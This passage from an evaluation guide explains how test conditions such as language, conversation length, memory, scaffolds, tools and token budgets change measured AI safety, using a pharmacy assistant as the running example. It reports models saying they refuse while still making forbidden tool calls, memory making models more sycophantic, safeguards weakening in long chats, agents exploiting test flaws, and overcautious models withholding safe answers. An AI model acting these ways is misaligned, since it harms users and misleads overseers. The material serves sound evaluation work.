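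Even an accurate translation can produce an invalid test item. Canadian reviewers in the joint exercise judged the Cantonese replies as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test copyright violations using T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem is out of copyright in Canada. The pharmacy chain from the earlier examples would have a similar problem with the names of medicines. American customers who write in English tend to say "Tylenol" or "acetaminophen", while Spanish speakers usually say "paracetamol" and may ask about a brand sold only in Mexico. A literal translation would not test whether the assistant recognises that a customer using these names is about to take the same drug twice.

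Many bilingual customers will also mix languages, as in "¿Puedo tomar Advil con mi blood pressure medicine?" The best source of such messages is the chain's own chat logs. Before launch, a tester can switch the drug names and medical terms in the Spanish items to English, then ask bilingual speakers which versions sound natural.

Replies can also mix languages. In the joint exercise this happened in every language except English and French, and one reply to a purely Telugu prompt switched to English partway through. If a reply gives a dose in Spanish and the warning in English, a customer who reads only Spanish will miss the warning.

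### Checking the grader in each language

Let $p$ be the true rate of harmful replies in a language, $r$ the share of them that the grader catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$m = rp + f(1-p)$$

If the share of harmful replies the grader catches ($r$) or the share of harmless replies it wrongly flags ($f$) differs between languages, the measured rates can hide a real gap or show a false one. Suppose the true rate of harmful replies is 2% in English and 4% in Hindi, and the grader never flags a harmless reply but catches 90% of harmful ones in English and 45% in Hindi. The measured rate would be 1.8% in both languages. Now suppose the true rate is 2% and the grader catches 90% of harmful replies in both languages, but it wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless replies in English and 2% in Hindi. The measured rate would be 2.0% in English and 3.8%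 in Hindi.

Differences this large are plausible. In the joint exercise, the grader and the human reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese verdicts, 15.0% of Telugu and 10.6% of Mandarin, but on 5% or less in English and Kiswahili. So plenty of training text in a language doesn't guarantee a reliable grader. But each institute reviewed its own languages, and some may have been stricter than others.

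The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful details. The grader often passed these. A pharmacy should expect the same with replies that say "ask your pharmacist" and then give an unsafe dose. SalamahBench won't help with this because it leaves out the category that covers medical advice. The stated reason is that current automated graders can't reliably judge whether a disclaimer is good enough.

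Choosing the wrong grader can reverse a safety ranking. Abdelnasser and colleagues graded the same Arabic replies with three guard models, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Of the three Arabic-focused models tested, Karnak had the most replies flagged by Qwen3Guard (19.8%) and the fewest flagged by PolyGuard (0.8%). Human experts then labelled 1,440 of the replies. Of the replies they labelled unsafe, Qwen3Guard had flagged 89%, Llama Guard 4 had flagged 23% and PolyGuard had flagged 7%. Companies also use guard models as filters, so a filter that works in English may let most harmful Arabic replies through. The study had no English replies for comparison, so it can't show how much of the weakness is due to Arabic.

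*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) criticises the widespread reliance on a single grader. But adding graders helps only if they are good. A majority vote of the three guard models caught only 28% of the unsafe Arabic replies, because the two weak models could outvote the strong one. The same paper warns that results can change with the language of the grading prompt, so a tester should try instructions in both English and the language of the replies, and keep whichever version agrees better with native speakers.

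Native speakers also have to check replies that the grader passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. Suppose a grader flags 100 of 10,000 Spanish replies. Reviewers check all 100 and find that 80 are harmful, then check 100 of the unflagged replies and find one more. At that rate, about 99 of the 9,900 unflagged replies are harmful, so the grader probably caught about 80 of 179, or 45%. It is easy to calculate 80 of 81 instead, by forgetting the unflagged replies that nobody checked. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, so the reviewers should check several hundred more unflagged replies.

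Qwen3Guard's 89% is probably too high for the same reason, since about half of the replies in that check had been flagged by at least one guard model.

Once the tester has estimates of $r$ and $f$ for each language, they can correct the measured rate:

$$p = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

In the example where the grader created a false gap, this correction turns Hindi's 3.8% back into 2%. It is only as accurate as the estimates it uses, and it becomes very unstable when a grader catches few harmful replies.

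### Why an average over languages misleads

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives harmful replies to 1% of English questions and 15% of Spanish ones, and that Spanish questions make up 3% of the test items but 20% of what customers ask.

| | English share | Spanish share | Overall harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 97% | 3% | 1.42% |
| Customers | 80% | 20% | 3.80% |

As with the dosage questions in the earlier example, the difference in language mix alone makes the rate in use nearly three times the test result. The test result can even improve while the product gets worse. If an update halved the English rate to 0.5% and raised the Spanish rate to 25%, the test result would fall from 1.42% to about 1.24%, while the rate among customers would rise from 3.8% to 5.4%.

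Giving every language an equal share of the test avoids tiny samples for some languages, but the test's mix of languages can still differ from that of a deployment's users. Anthropic appears to weight languages equally, because the overall harmless rates in the Sonnet 4.6 system card equal the unweighted averages of the rates for the seven languages. Korean therefore makes up a seventh of the overall rate, even for a company with almost no Korean users.

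An average over subjects can also hide a language problem. Under the same grader, Qwen 3.8's overall harmful rate rose from 1.4% in standard Arabic to between 2.5% and 3.6% in the dialects. For requests involving intellectual property, it rose from 3.0% to between 17.5% and 33.1%. Those requests made up 2% of the benchmark, so they barely affected the overall rate.

Reweighting the languages by their share of use would give the pharmacy the correct overall rate of 3.8%, but a customer who writes in Spanish would still get a harmful reply 15% of the time. The chain needs a separate rate for Spanish and the number of test items used to measure it. With 1,000 test items, only 30 would be in Spanish, and if four of them failed, the 95% interval for the Spanish rate would run from about 4% to 31%.

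## Testing long conversations and long inputs

A test that sends a model one short question leaves out most of the text that surrounds a question in real use. The pharmacy chain's customer may ask about ibuprofen after thirty turns about a late delivery, or paste in a ten-page hospital letter first. The chain's software may search its medicine leaflets and add the passages it finds to the context, which is called retrieval. The assistant may also have memory, meaning notes the software saved from her earlier chats. Testers should vary conversation length, pasted text, retrieval and memory separately, because a fix for one may not help with the others.

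### How earlier text changes a reply

To calculate each new token, a model gives every token in the context a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In a simplified case, an instruction that scores $a$ higher than each of $n$ other tokens gets the weight

$$w = \frac{e^a}{e^a + n}$$

If $a$ is 7, the instruction has 52% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens but only 2% among 50,000. Real models repeat this calculation many times with different scores, and training can teach them to keep using the system prompt. The formula only explains why an early instruction can lose influence in a long chat or alongside a long document.

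The model's own replies are also part of the context. If it tells the customer at turn 2 that ibuprofen is fine, and she mentions at turn 5 that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, the model may build on its earlier answer instead of correcting it.

Earlier text can also be lost, because many applications replace the older turns with a summary when a chat gets too long, which is called compaction. If the summary omits the warfarin, the model can't take it into account. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares how models use earlier evidence as a conversation grows and after compaction. Two small Qwen models got much worse in long conversations and partly recovered after compaction, while a larger one kept declining. Results from long chats tested without compaction may therefore not apply to a product that uses it.

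### Tasks spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions for tasks such as coding and school maths into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model got the whole instruction at once. When the researchers put all the pieces in one message as a list, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so little of the loss came from rewording the instructions.

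The models mainly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). Scores in good runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then relied on those answers. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it got with the full instruction.

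Newer models have the same problem to a slightly lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team reran the test on these models and found a drop of 33%, with some models losing only 10–20% on Python tasks. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models lost at least 31% in the same kind of test, and extra training recovered 75–100% of the loss. The problem also appears when users change their requirements. In the eight-turn coding conversations of *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), 40–73% of tasks lost previously correct behaviour, depending on the model, and later turns rarely restored it.

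These studies measure competence rather than refusals. They still matter to the pharmacy, because customers may not mention their age, allergies or other medicines in the first message.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that violates its safeguards.

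OpenAI wrote that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had prompted the post. Edwards (2025) reported in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* that the post followed a New York Times story about a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT.

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models and add parental controls. OpenAI estimates that a later GPT-5 update reduced undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in recent use. The Decoder reported that the share of suicide-related responses meeting OpenAI's standard rose from 77% to 91%, and that OpenAI put reliability in longer, more challenging conversations above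 95%. The last figure combines conversations of many lengths, so it can't show whether reliability keeps falling as they get longer.

In 2026, OpenAI added safety summaries, which give the model context about risks that emerged earlier. OpenAI reports that with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of potential harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they may sometimes give the model incorrect context.

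Anthropic tests single messages and whole conversations separately. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, without production filters.

| Subject | Single messages, API | Conversations, API | Single messages, claude.ai | Conversations, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% | 69% | 100% | 90% |
| Child safety | 100% | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Election misuse | 100% | 91% | 100% | 91% |

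The single-message figures are the share of replies that were harmless, while the conversation figures are the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad reply fails the whole conversation. Suppose the conversations about self-harm had ten turns. If each reply had a 0.72% chance of failing, as in the single-message test, 93% of conversations would pass. For only 69% to pass, each reply would need about a 3.6% chance of failing.

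Strict scoring therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but length may not explain the rest. The conversations also used a different grading rubric, and a Claude model played the users, whose aims and tactics Anthropic's experts had specified. More turns can also help a model recognize bad intent. In child safety conversations, Opus 5 sometimes accepted a harmless-sounding reason for a request, then refused when later turns made the intent clearer.

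### Retrieved text and long documents

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 34 open-weight models the same 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under six conditions. A radiologist had labelled in advance which answer options could lead to meaningful harm if someone acted on them. Wrongly choosing one of these options counted as a high-risk error.

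| Text supplied with the question | Correct | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| A short, accurate explanation (clean evidence) | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus a distracting sentence (conflicting evidence) | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Passages from one search (standard retrieval) | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search (agentic retrieval) | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
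| As many passages as would fit (maximum context) | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

The researchers called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky, and hardly changed when they repeated the question, usually 20 times. The radiologist wrote the clean evidence knowing the correct answer, so the results with it are an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve.

Agentic retrieval produced more correct answers than standard retrieval, but also more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence. Compared with providing no evidence, it reduced dangerous overconfidence in 14 models and increased it in 18. Filling the context to its maximum barely changed accuracy, slightly reduced high-risk errors and made replies take 50% longer. The set-up also included contexts of 32,000 and 100,000 tokens, but the paper gives results only for the maximum, which differs between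 models. The results therefore don't show at what length behaviour starts to change.

Safety and accuracy diverged less than the title suggests. High-risk errors made up 40–47% of wrong answers in every condition, so they mostly rose and fell with the total number of wrong answers. The two retrieval methods differed by 0.7 points in high-risk errors, or one to two questions per model.

Every model got the same search report for a given question, so a few bad reports could also have a large effect. On one question, 29.4% of models made a high-risk error without evidence, 11.8% with standard retrieval, and 91.2% with the agentic report. A company that tests its assistant with one stored set of search results could miss a failure like this, or overestimate how common it is.

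Wind and colleagues found that the condition explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, compared with 8% for the model family. Much of that 45% probably comes from the two conditions with near-ideal evidence, which real products won't have. The absolute rates are also uncertain, because the first radiologist labelled 33.4% of answer options high-risk and a second, working independently, labelled 69.0%.

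Each of these tests was a single question, but in a conversation the software also has to decide what to search for at each turn. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, Handa and Azad (2026) turned 750 factual questions into conversations that revealed one clue at a time, and tested ten models with seven retrieval methods. Answer scores fell by 11.7% when the software searched with all the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message.

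Some of the loss came from worse searches. For BM25, a standard keyword method, rewording the question as a list of clues cut the share of needed passages it found from 45.6% to 18.6%. But even when the software found every needed passage in both versions, the conversation scored 11.6 points lower than the single question. Testers should save the retrieved passages along with the replies, so they can tell a failed search from a failure to use the results.

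The loss varied a lot between models. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points higher than Gemma on single questions but about the same in conversations, so a buyer who compared only single-question scores would have overrated Llama.

### Memory from earlier sessions

Memory can make a model more sycophantic, because it brings a user's past opinions into new conversations. In *PersistBench* (2026), five models answered 200 questions with and without stored memories. Without memories, about 30% of answers were sycophantic on average, and the rate was substantially higher for every model with them. The grader saw the memories in both conditions, so it may have counted some answers as sycophantic for agreeing with a belief the model had never seen. That would make the effect of memory look smaller than it was.

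The way software stores memories also affects sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares three memory systems with giving the model the old chats. Models were more sycophantic with the memory systems, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes from a chat. One plausible reason is that a note can record the customer's claim ("takes ibuprofen with warfarin, says it's fine") but omit the assistant's correction. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced sycophancy, as did summarising the history.

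Interaction context doesn't make every model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles did not increase sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because the model was bad at building them, and that context about the user did not increase it in GPT 5.1.

Turning memory off would also lose useful facts such as allergies. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore tests whether a model can ignore, limit, update or use a memory as appropriate. The pharmacy's assistant should use a recorded penicillin allergy, update the medicine list when the customer stops taking a tablet, and ignore her old opinion that dosage limits are too cautious. A test that only counts how often the assistant agrees with the customer would not detect that it had forgotten her allergy.

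### Building the tests

Laban and colleagues' design also works for safety questions. The pharmacy can send the same facts as one ordinary message, as a list in one message, and over five turns. Comparing the first two shows the effect of wording, and comparing the last two shows the effect of splitting the facts across turns. To test document length, the pharmacy can ask the same question after a short letter and after the same letter padded with irrelevant pages. It should also vary where the letter appears among those pages, since a model may use text at the start or end better than text in the middle.

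Testers also have to supply the user's side of each conversation. A fixed script takes little effort and gives every model the same messages, but those messages may stop making sense after the model's replies. For example, a scripted customer might write "Great, I'll take two" just after the assistant has told her not to buy any. Testers can avoid this by scripting the assistant's earlier replies too and testing only the last one. But then the model can't make a mistake at turn 2 and build on it, which is one of the main failures a long test should find.

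A simulated user, played by another model, can respond to what the assistant writes. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred simulated conversations by hand and found errors in fewer than 5%, and errors that disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%. But a simulation can follow its instructions and still be unrealistic. The simulated users always supplied all the necessary facts by the end, so the researchers think losses with real users are probably larger. The simulated users also revealed just one fact per turn, which may be harsher on the model than what most people do.

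Simulated users also add randomness. With GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0, the gap between good and bad runs was 51.0 points when the simulated user ran at temperature 1 and 40.5 points at 0.5. Testers should therefore keep the simulator's model, prompt and temperature fixed when comparing assistants, and read a sample of the conversations. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* provides code for such tests.

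The third option is to replay a real conversation up to some point and have the new model write the next reply. OpenAI also uses this method. The customer's messages are real, but the earlier replies come from the old assistant. If those replies were careful, they may keep the new model careful too. A replay also can't go much further than one reply, because nobody knows how the customer would have responded to the new answer.

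Replays give the pharmacy the best estimate of how often the next reply fails in ordinary chats, and simulated users are better for finding mistakes that build up over several turns. Scripts are most useful for checking whether length itself makes the model worse. Longer conversations have more chances to fail even if the model stays equally reliable, so the pharmacy should ask the same dosage question at turns 1, 10 and 30 of a scripted chat and compare how often the reply to it fails.

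## Testing tools, scaffolds and computing budgets

A scaffold can change the question a model receives. Suppose a customer of the pharmacy chain writes, "I'm on warfarin. How much ibuprofen can I take for my back?" A scaffold that splits up tasks might send the model two questions, one about treatments for back pain and one about the maximum dose of ibuprofen. The model could answer both correctly without receiving the word "warfarin", and the combined answer might recommend a dangerous dose.

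Scaffolds also add text, such as tool descriptions, search results and instructions to check an answer before sending it. They control what the model can still see from earlier steps, how often it can retry and when it has to stop. A test of the model without a scaffold leaves all of this out.

### The same questions through three scaffolds

David Gringras measured the effect of scaffolds in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. The figures here come from its October 2026 version. He tested six leading models, as they stood in February 2026, on four safety benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third set of questions tests for sycophancy. The fourth benchmark combines two sets of requests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, to see whether the model refuses the right ones. Each model answered the same items in four ways:

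- Direct: a single API call with no scaffold.
- ReAct: the model reasons, can use a simple tool such as a calculator, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds.
- Multi-agent: a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, which the model can then revise once.
- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call and then combines the answers.

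Gringras collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Of the 2,696 he excluded, 2,000 were sycophancy answers that had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Before collecting data, he pre-registered his hypotheses and planned analysis, including an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points. He added the sycophancy questions in an addendum, after realising that the ones he first registered only tested knowledge about AI.

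Direct calls gave safe answers 75.9% of the time. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each scored 0.8 points lower, which is within the margin. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with map-reduce | Not sycophantic, direct | Not sycophantic, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
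| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | 11.0% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | +0.8 | – | – |

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 got 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 got 18.8 points better. A buyer who looked at the direct results would have expected a huge difference between the two models, but with map-reduce they were almost equal.

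The multi-agent scaffold's small average effect also comes from gains and losses that mostly cancel out. The scaffold raised scores on TruthfulQA by 4.1 points, but on BBQ it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 11.9 points and DeepSeek's by 9.6. An average effect within 2 points is therefore not a sufficient reason to skip testing a particular product.

### Why map-reduce scored lower

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce handles such a question in three steps:

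1. The first call receives the full question with its answer options and writes the sub-questions.
2. Each worker call receives one sub-question, usually without the options, and answers it as an open question.
3. The last call receives the original question, the options and the workers' answers, and has to pick an option.

To check this, Gringras logged the text sent in each call for 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 first calls but in only 8 of the 423 worker calls. (Some of the questions had no options to begin with.)

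He then gave the options back to the workers and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Of the 1,000 answers, 854 were safe with direct calls, 681 with ordinary map-reduce and 784 with the options restored. Restoring the options therefore recovered about 60% of the loss overall, though the share ranged from 91% for Opus 4.6 to nothing for Llama 4. The new version also told the workers to consider the options, so that instruction may explain part of the recovery.

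Some of the remaining loss may come from other instructions in the scaffold. In a separate experiment, six models answered BBQ questions through chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With neutral instructions, accuracy stayed within 4 points of a direct call. With strong instructions to look for bias, every model's accuracy fell, by between 2.3 points (Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). The models had become too cautious, and the rate at which they said it was impossible to tell when the passage did contain the answer rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. In contrast, strong instructions to look for misconceptions improved every model's performance on TruthfulQA. If the pharmacy adds a reviewer that looks for unsafe medical advice, it should check whether the assistant starts withholding safe answers too.

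Two scaffolds with the same name can also behave differently. On 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points with Gringras's map-reduce scaffold and 4 points with a version from the LangChain framework. The workers in the LangChain version also see the original question.

The pharmacy's customers don't send answer options, so this exact fault wouldn't affect them. But a scaffold could drop "warfarin" in the same way. The pharmacy can catch this by logging the text of every call, as Gringras did, not just the customer's question and the final reply.

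### Multiple choice or free text

Because the options were missing, Gringras tested the effect of the answer format alone by giving five models 220 questions in both formats. The last two rows are comparison tests that don't measure safety.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% |
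| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Except on the facts about AI, the format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. It also changed which model looked least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 in multiple choice (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6) to Opus 4.6 in free text (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

Gringras warns that he scored the two formats differently. A program extracted the chosen option from multiple-choice answers, while a language model graded the free-text answers. The gaps could therefore come from the models' answers, from a lenient grader or from both. The comparison tests don't settle this, because the one on AI facts used only ten questions and a few MMLU questions made little sense without their options.

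His earlier forum post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, is still online with some figures that he later revised. It gives a BBQ format gap of 16.2 points, compared with 4.8 in the October version. The post also concludes that the scaffold effect was a format effect, whereas the October version more cautiously calls the lost options a plausible explanation for part of the decline.

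Gringras acknowledges other limits. He built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, although map-reduce still lowers scores by 5.6 points if Opus is left out. The scaffolds were simple and had no outside tools such as web search. Only about a quarter of the logged ReAct runs included a call to the simple tools that were available. The small ReAct effect is therefore weak evidence about agents that can change records or spend money. He also did not test dangerous capabilities.

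### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

In a chat, a model refuses by writing that it won't help, but a model with tools also has to avoid making the harmful tool call. If someone asks the pharmacy's assistant for a neighbour's order history, the assistant might look up the history and then write that it can't share such information. A grader that read only the reply would count this as a refusal.

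Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, compared five open models' refusals in chat with their tool calls. They gave each model 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, once as plain chat and once with tools, such as one for retrieving patient records. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as those asking for protected health data.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools |
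|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama would have scored about equally safe in a chat test, but with tools, Qwen was more than twice as likely as Llama to make an unsafe call for a request it had refused in chat. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it seems because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped every model, but even with them, Qwen made unsafe calls for 39% of the requests it had refused in chat.

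The requests in the tool condition named specific tools, so the wording and the tools changed together. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates some of these factors in two small models. Describing the task as agent work without providing tools left refusals about the same (for Qwen3 8B, 97.1% without the description and 99.0% with it). Refusals fell when the models had tools, and fell further when the prompt included an instruction to act.

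Larger commercial models have this problem too, though the gap varies a lot between studies. In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), GPT-4o clearly refused ten harmful requests every time in chat, but only 53.3% of the time as a web agent, based on 30 runs. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that process images as well as text, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without tools and 18.1% with them.

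*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models and found that all of them sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden tool call anyway. The system prompt had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of conversations with a neutral prompt, 73% with safety reminders and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Most of the scenarios used jailbreaks, so models probably make forbidden calls less often with ordinary users. But the effect of the prompt is relevant to the pharmacy, whose system prompt might well contain a line like "always look up the order first". Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of conversations with the neutral prompt, but mostly because it used no tools at all in 74% of them, which isn't an option for an assistant that has to look up orders.

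The effect of a refusal also depends on whether it comes before or after the tool call. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), open models made the retrieval call and then declined the request in their replies. If the call only reads a record and the reply withholds it, the neighbour's privacy is mostly intact, but a refusal that follows a call to cancel a prescription comes too late to prevent the cancellation.

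A scaffold can make a model refuse less often without making it more harmful, however. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models with and without scaffolds built for scientific work. With a scaffold called DrugAgent, GPT-6-Luna's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 46.0% to 8.7%, but the share that produced a successful harmful answer also fell, from 2.7% to 1.3%. In another case, DrugAgent raised the harmful success rate by 70 points and lowered accuracy on a science test by 34 points. Testers should therefore record tool calls and their consequences separately from the wording of the reply. They should also run legitimate requests, because an assistant that stops using its tools will look safe even though it is useless.

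### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra

Scaffolds can affect measured ability even more than measured safety. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% for the model with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives every model the same minimal "Standard" scaffold that carries forward nothing except any notes the model writes. The second scaffold, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to compact long conversations.

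| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a big difference with the Standard scaffold and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Someone who tested reasoning effort with only one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run ($18,817 versus $26,098).

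OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains a similar gap for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and used a sixth of the output tokens.

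OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but its argument is reasonable, since ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent use both settings. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its minimal scaffold, which lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. It now publishes both scores with labels.

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different scaffold, called Standard. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard scaffold and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. A company that builds on Astra can use the features behind the 99.9% score, but if its software discards the reasoning between steps, it may get performance closer to the 62.7% score.

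### How a small budget hides an ability

A test also limits the tokens, tool calls, time or money a model can use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test by up to 59%, so the scores at 10 million tokens partly reflected the limit.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why this matters most for the most serious tasks. In AISI's cybersecurity tests and software tests by the research group METR, tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. One AISI test simulates a network attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks, even for models that could succeed with more tokens.

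The institute found that success on its hacking tasks rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles. If $s_0$ is the success rate at budget $B_0$ and each doubling adds $d$, the rate at budget $B$ is

$$s(B) = s_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{B}{B_0}$$

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds about 5.4 points. A developer who treats 20% as the danger threshold and tests with 10 million tokens would see a success rate of about 17.5% and pass the model, but it would cross the threshold at about 14 million. This pattern can't hold forever, since no success rate exceeds 100%, so it is safer to use it to estimate results between tested budgets than beyond them.

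Larger budgets can be affordable for the person using the model. The institute's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, each success would cost about $33. Testing costs much more because it takes many tasks and repeated runs, which helps explain why testers set low limits. Someone who leaves an agent running overnight has no reason to use the same limits.

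The problem may grow as models improve. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. AISI estimates that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often on tasks that take about 14 hours. A company that keeps the same low limit for every new model could therefore miss much of the increase in risk.

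More tokens don't improve scores on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, scores stopped rising within the usual budget. The institute suggests that agents gain most from extra tokens when they can check their own work, for example by running code. In some runs, McFadyen and colleagues also told the models whether each answer was correct, which real users often can't do.

High scores need checking too, because an agent can exploit a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. OpenAI cites an evaluation by METR, which first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks of about 13 hours. After reviewers removed successes that came from exploiting such flaws, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

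Testers making a claim about what a model can do should report scores at several budgets and say whether scores were still rising at the largest one. The pharmacy chain should instead test its assistant with the limits it will have in use. If the assistant can make at most five tool calls per customer question, the test should allow five. If the chain later raises the limit to fifty, it should test again, because the assistant will have many more chances to make a call it shouldn't.

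## Comparing test results with real use

Each test described so far changes a condition that somebody has thought of. These tests can't reveal a condition that nobody listed, or a kind of failure that nobody built a grader for. To find those, testers have to compare their results with what happens when people use the model.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

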